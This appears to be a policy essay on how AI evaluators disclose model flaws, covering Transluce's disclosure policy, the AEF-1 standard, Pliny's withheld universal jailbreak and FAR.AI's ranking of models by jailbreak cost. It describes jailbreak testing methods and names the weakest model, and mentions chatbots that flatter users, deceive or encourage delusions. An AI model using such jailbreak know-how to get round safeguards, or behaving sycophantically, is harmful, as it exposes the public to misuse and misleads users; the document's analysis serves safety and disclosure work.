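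The condition about a fix suits universal jailbreaks poorly. Transluce names them as an example of a security vulnerability, but few jailbreaks would qualify if the fix had to be complete. Transluce presumably counts a partial defence, such as a classifier trained to catch the technique, as a fix. The policy would be clearer if it defined the term.

Most of the problems Transluce studies are behavioural flaws, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception, hate speech and bad responses to people in mental distress. For these flaws, it decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the notice period, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. Transluce has little reason to wait if publishing would help people choose a safer product without helping attackers.

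This division is sensible because an embargo protects people from attackers, and many behavioural flaws involve no attacker. But the categories overlap. Transluce lists extremism as a behavioural flaw, and a detailed account of how to get a chatbot to write recruitment material could help a recruiter. In such cases, deciding whether to keep the details secret matters more than how the flaw is classified.

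### Exceptions to the policy

Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as instructions for making CBRN materials. It is particularly cautious about models with downloadable weights. It may also give a developer more detail than it gives the public, much as attack papers sometimes leave out their prompts.

This exception depends on someone's judgement of what is hazardous. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, makes that judgement easier to check. It withholds material that appears in a reference set called BioTIER or that outside advisers from universities, civil society and governments consider dangerous. If it redacts a report, it says whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

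A second exception lets Transluce withhold some attack prompts to test the repair, although it tries to give developers representative examples that they can reproduce. For example, Transluce might have 60 prompts that use the same technique and send the developer 40. If the repaired model resists all 40 but still fails on 15 of the other 20, the developer has blocked particular prompts and left the technique working. Withholding prompts also leaves the developer with fewer examples to learn from.

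Transluce may also give no advance notice to a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives developers a reason to offer legal protection and spares Transluce from handing evidence to a company that might sue. Depending on what Transluce accepts as "reasonable", the exception could apply widely, because Klyman, Longpre and colleagues found in 2025 that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

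Under this exception, a company's customers, or people an attacker might harm with its model, would suffer for the company's bad policy. Transluce could reduce this risk by sending the warning through CERT/CC or another intermediary. Because the exception is optional, Transluce could also warn a hostile company anyway when a flaw is especially dangerous.

The policy's broadest exception is for binding agreements. Evaluators sometimes have to sign a non-disclosure agreement to get access to unreleased models or internal records, and the agreement may stop Transluce from following its policy. Transluce promises to follow the policy's spirit as far as the agreement allows. How well the policy protects the public in these cases therefore depends on the terms Transluce negotiates before it starts work.

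An agreement can restrict publication without hiding the restriction. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. SecureBio goes further and gives developers no authority to remove unfavourable results.

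Evaluators may find such terms hard to get. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that leading developers largely control who tests their models and what becomes public. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in September to place evaluators inside their companies, and Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publication have begun to threaten those evaluators' independence.

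Transluce's last exception lets it redact sensitive personal information that it comes across during a test.

### Two invented findings

Suppose that on 1 March Transluce finds a universal jailbreak that gets Company A's public chatbot to help with biological weapons, and suspects that the technique also works on Company B's chatbot. The jailbreak is a security vulnerability, so Transluce would tell Company A first and might warn Company B. It would normally publish by 30 April.

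If Company A is testing a new classifier in April and asks for two more weeks, Transluce can agree. If Company A has not replied, Transluce should publish on time. It could describe the weakness in general terms and give the date of its report, but withhold the prompts and the model's answers. That would let the public know about the failure without giving anyone instructions for a weapon.

Company B's case is harder because B may have less time to respond. If Transluce does not confirm until 10 April that B's chatbot is affected, publishing on 30 April would leave B only 20 days, and the policy doesn't make clear whether B would get its own 60 days. Publishing only a general description with no prompts on 30 April would reduce the danger, and Transluce could delay the technical details until B had had a fair chance to respond.

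Suppose Transluce finds that a companion chatbot encourages users' delusions during long conversations. This behavioural flaw can hurt people even if no attacker learns about it, and users and their families could act on a warning immediately. If a repair would take months of retraining, Transluce should publish as soon as it has checked its results, and send the evidence to the developer at the same time.

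The decision is closer if the problem began with a recent update that the developer could reverse in a day. Transluce's questions about a fix would then support advance notice, but its question about secrecy would still support publication, because silence would protect nobody. A day's notice would do little harm and might lead to a fix that protects people who never see the warning, but a 60-day wait would be hard to justify.

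### AEF-1 and who follows it

Transluce designed its disclosure policy to meet requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard for organisations that test other companies' AI systems. According to Transluce, evaluators must publish and implement a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover during independent evaluations. Transluce mentions no deadline in the requirement, so evaluators may be able to comply with very different waiting periods. With a published policy, developers still know what to expect, and outsiders can see when an evaluator breaks its own rules.

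AEF-1's full name is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Its other requirements cover matters such as access to models, conflicts of interest and control over the analysis. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, issued the first version in December 2025. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, an invitation to the network's public launch in San Diego, promised that a new standard would be released there. Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, chairs the Forum, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Transluce therefore has a leading role in the body whose rule it follows.

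*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members of the Forum: Transluce, METR, RAND, SecureBio, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and a Princeton University group that compares AI agents. It also reports that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of the standard. Membership does not prove that an organisation follows every requirement, but SecureBio says it helped develop AEF-1 and has adopted it, and METR has used the standard's checklist in its reports.

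Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes the standard's rules on conflicts of interest. The checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor, but none specifically about recent jobs or pending offers. Bak-Coleman cites a METR assessment of Anthropic in which the answer to the checklist question was "No" even though one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic.

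This matters for disclosure because policies like Transluce's let the evaluator decide whether a flaw is a security vulnerability, whether a developer is acting in good faith and whether to agree to a delay. An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer, or needs its permission for the next test, has a reason to be lenient. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with the pressure created by needing permission. Evaluators could make that pressure more visible by publishing how often they granted extensions, to which developers and for how long.

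The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, addresses part of the problem. More than 100 signatories ask leading developers to use several evaluation organisations that keep full editorial control. They also want evaluators to be open about their methods, findings and terms of access. If several organisations found the same flaw, one of them could not easily keep it quiet as a favour.

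### Why Pliny withheld a jailbreak

AEF-1 is voluntary and written for organisations, so it does not bind an individual like Pliny. On 24 July 2026, Pliny claimed to have discovered a universal technique but declined to release it, citing the political climate and a fear of model bans. The technique's existence remains unverified, as does Pliny's disputed bypass of Claude Fable 5 in June.

The fear had a recent basis. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's leading models, followed by a two-week restricted release of GPT-5.6. Someone who believes the public should have access to powerful models could reasonably worry that another well-publicised jailbreak would take that access away.

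Pliny has presented open jailbreaking as a way to show people what models can really do. There is a serious case for this, because developers advertise their safeguards and a working prompt lets anyone check those claims without relying on the company or an evaluator it has chosen. Publication also reaches every developer at once, including those that have no reporting channel or ignore reports. No company can then keep the finding secret with a non-disclosure agreement or privately dismiss it as too minor.

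Open release also avoids giving a few insiders an advantage. If a jailbreak is kept private, attackers may still find it and share it among themselves while ordinary users believe the safeguards work. Researchers who cannot get into a bounty programme can study a public jailbreak and build defences against it. For jailbreaks that only produce rude jokes or reveal a chatbot's hidden instructions, these benefits can easily outweigh the harm.

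The case for publishing a prompt immediately is much weaker for a universal jailbreak that gets models to give useful help with weapons, because attackers see the prompt before any developer can respond. Having an independent tester confirm the failure and publish a description without the prompt would keep most of the public benefit. Transluce's approach is better for such findings, provided that it publishes when the waiting period ends.

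Pliny withheld the technique out of worry about how governments would respond, whereas Transluce considers whether the details would help malicious people more than defenders. Either concern can lead a tester to keep a jailbreak from the public, but they can lead to different decisions about telling the developer. Under Transluce's policy, the developer would normally learn about a universal jailbreak first. A finder who fears a ban may not want to tell the developer either, because Anthropic has promised to notify government officials about significant jailbreaks.

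If nobody reports a jailbreak to the developers, anyone who discovers the technique independently can still use it. Officials who respond to jailbreaks by withdrawing models may therefore see fewer reports without making the models any safer. One unconfirmed post is weak evidence that this is happening, but withdrawing models does give testers a reason not to report what they find.

Withholding a technique also makes claims about it hard to check. FAR.AI published a comparison of four leading models five days after Pliny's announcement. It did not find a universal jailbreak for two of them, but that does not refute Pliny's claim. Pliny could show the technique in confidence to a testing body, which could then publish which models it worked on and how often. Alternatively, Pliny could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text of the prompt. Anyone who later saw the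 prompt could confirm that it had not changed since July, although the hash would not show that it had ever worked.

### Publishing a ranking of models

FAR.AI took a different approach and published which models were easiest to jailbreak. It sent several hundred thousand prompts to the four models, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Grok 4.5 was the weakest, and finding a jailbreak for cyberattacks alone cost an estimated $24. Some of the techniques came from public forums and code repositories that a person could find in about fifteen minutes.

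FAR.AI released the models' names and scores, its classification of jailbreak techniques, its method for calculating costs, and excerpts from jailbreaks that worked. It says it held some attacks back. It also published a minimum standard for safeguards, based on defences that at least some developers already use. FAR.AI does not say in the announcement whether it warned the developers before publishing. Under Transluce's policy, universal jailbreaks like these would normally call for advance notice, and the case for notice is stronger because FAR.AI says defences exist for every weakness it found.

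The ranking helps attackers somewhat even without the prompts. An attacker who does not know which of the four models are weak might try them in random order and give up on each after spending $300. This attacker would try an average of 0.67 strong models before reaching a weak one, so the ranking would save about $200. That is not much to a determined group, which could also learn from online forums which models are easy to jailbreak.

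The ranking may matter more to people with less patience. FAR.AI argues that people will probably try other models after one refuses them, so public safety depends on the weakest models. But it accepts that some of these people would give up or attract attention while searching. A ranking that shows them which model is weakest makes both outcomes less likely. This is a good reason to give the developer of that model a short, fixed period to improve its safeguards before the ranking appears.

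Buyers may not act on the information. A shop that wants a customer service chatbot may still choose the cheapest model, because it has little to lose if a stranger uses the same model to plan a chemical attack. Governments have more reason to care. FAR.AI suggests they could make its minimum standard a condition of public contracts, which would give developers a financial reason to meet it. Public embarrassment may also push developers to improve, since a developer cannot easily claim that better safeguards are impossible when its competitors already use them.

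On balance, FAR.AI was right to name the models. Anonymous results would have shown that safeguards vary, but nobody could have held the developers with the weakest safeguards responsible or checked later whether they had improved. Publishing the excerpts requires more caution than naming the models. Each score should also include the date and version of the model, so that a developer that repairs its safeguards is not judged by outdated results.

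Government testers have not settled how much to publish. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI's 2025 account named ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 but left out the attacks. In a summary of a discussion among evaluators, the institute describes a tension between openness about methods and the need to stop others from reproducing dangerous capabilities, and it calls the question of what to share unresolved. The Canadian government guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, favours as much transparency as possible and, where feasible, enough detail for other evaluators to repeat a test.

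NAAIMES, an international network of ten members including the UK, the US and the European Union, completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. The guidance does not cover tests of safeguards or red teaming (NAAIMES, 2026), so testers who find jailbreaks still have no shared government rule on when to name a model or how much of an attack to reveal.
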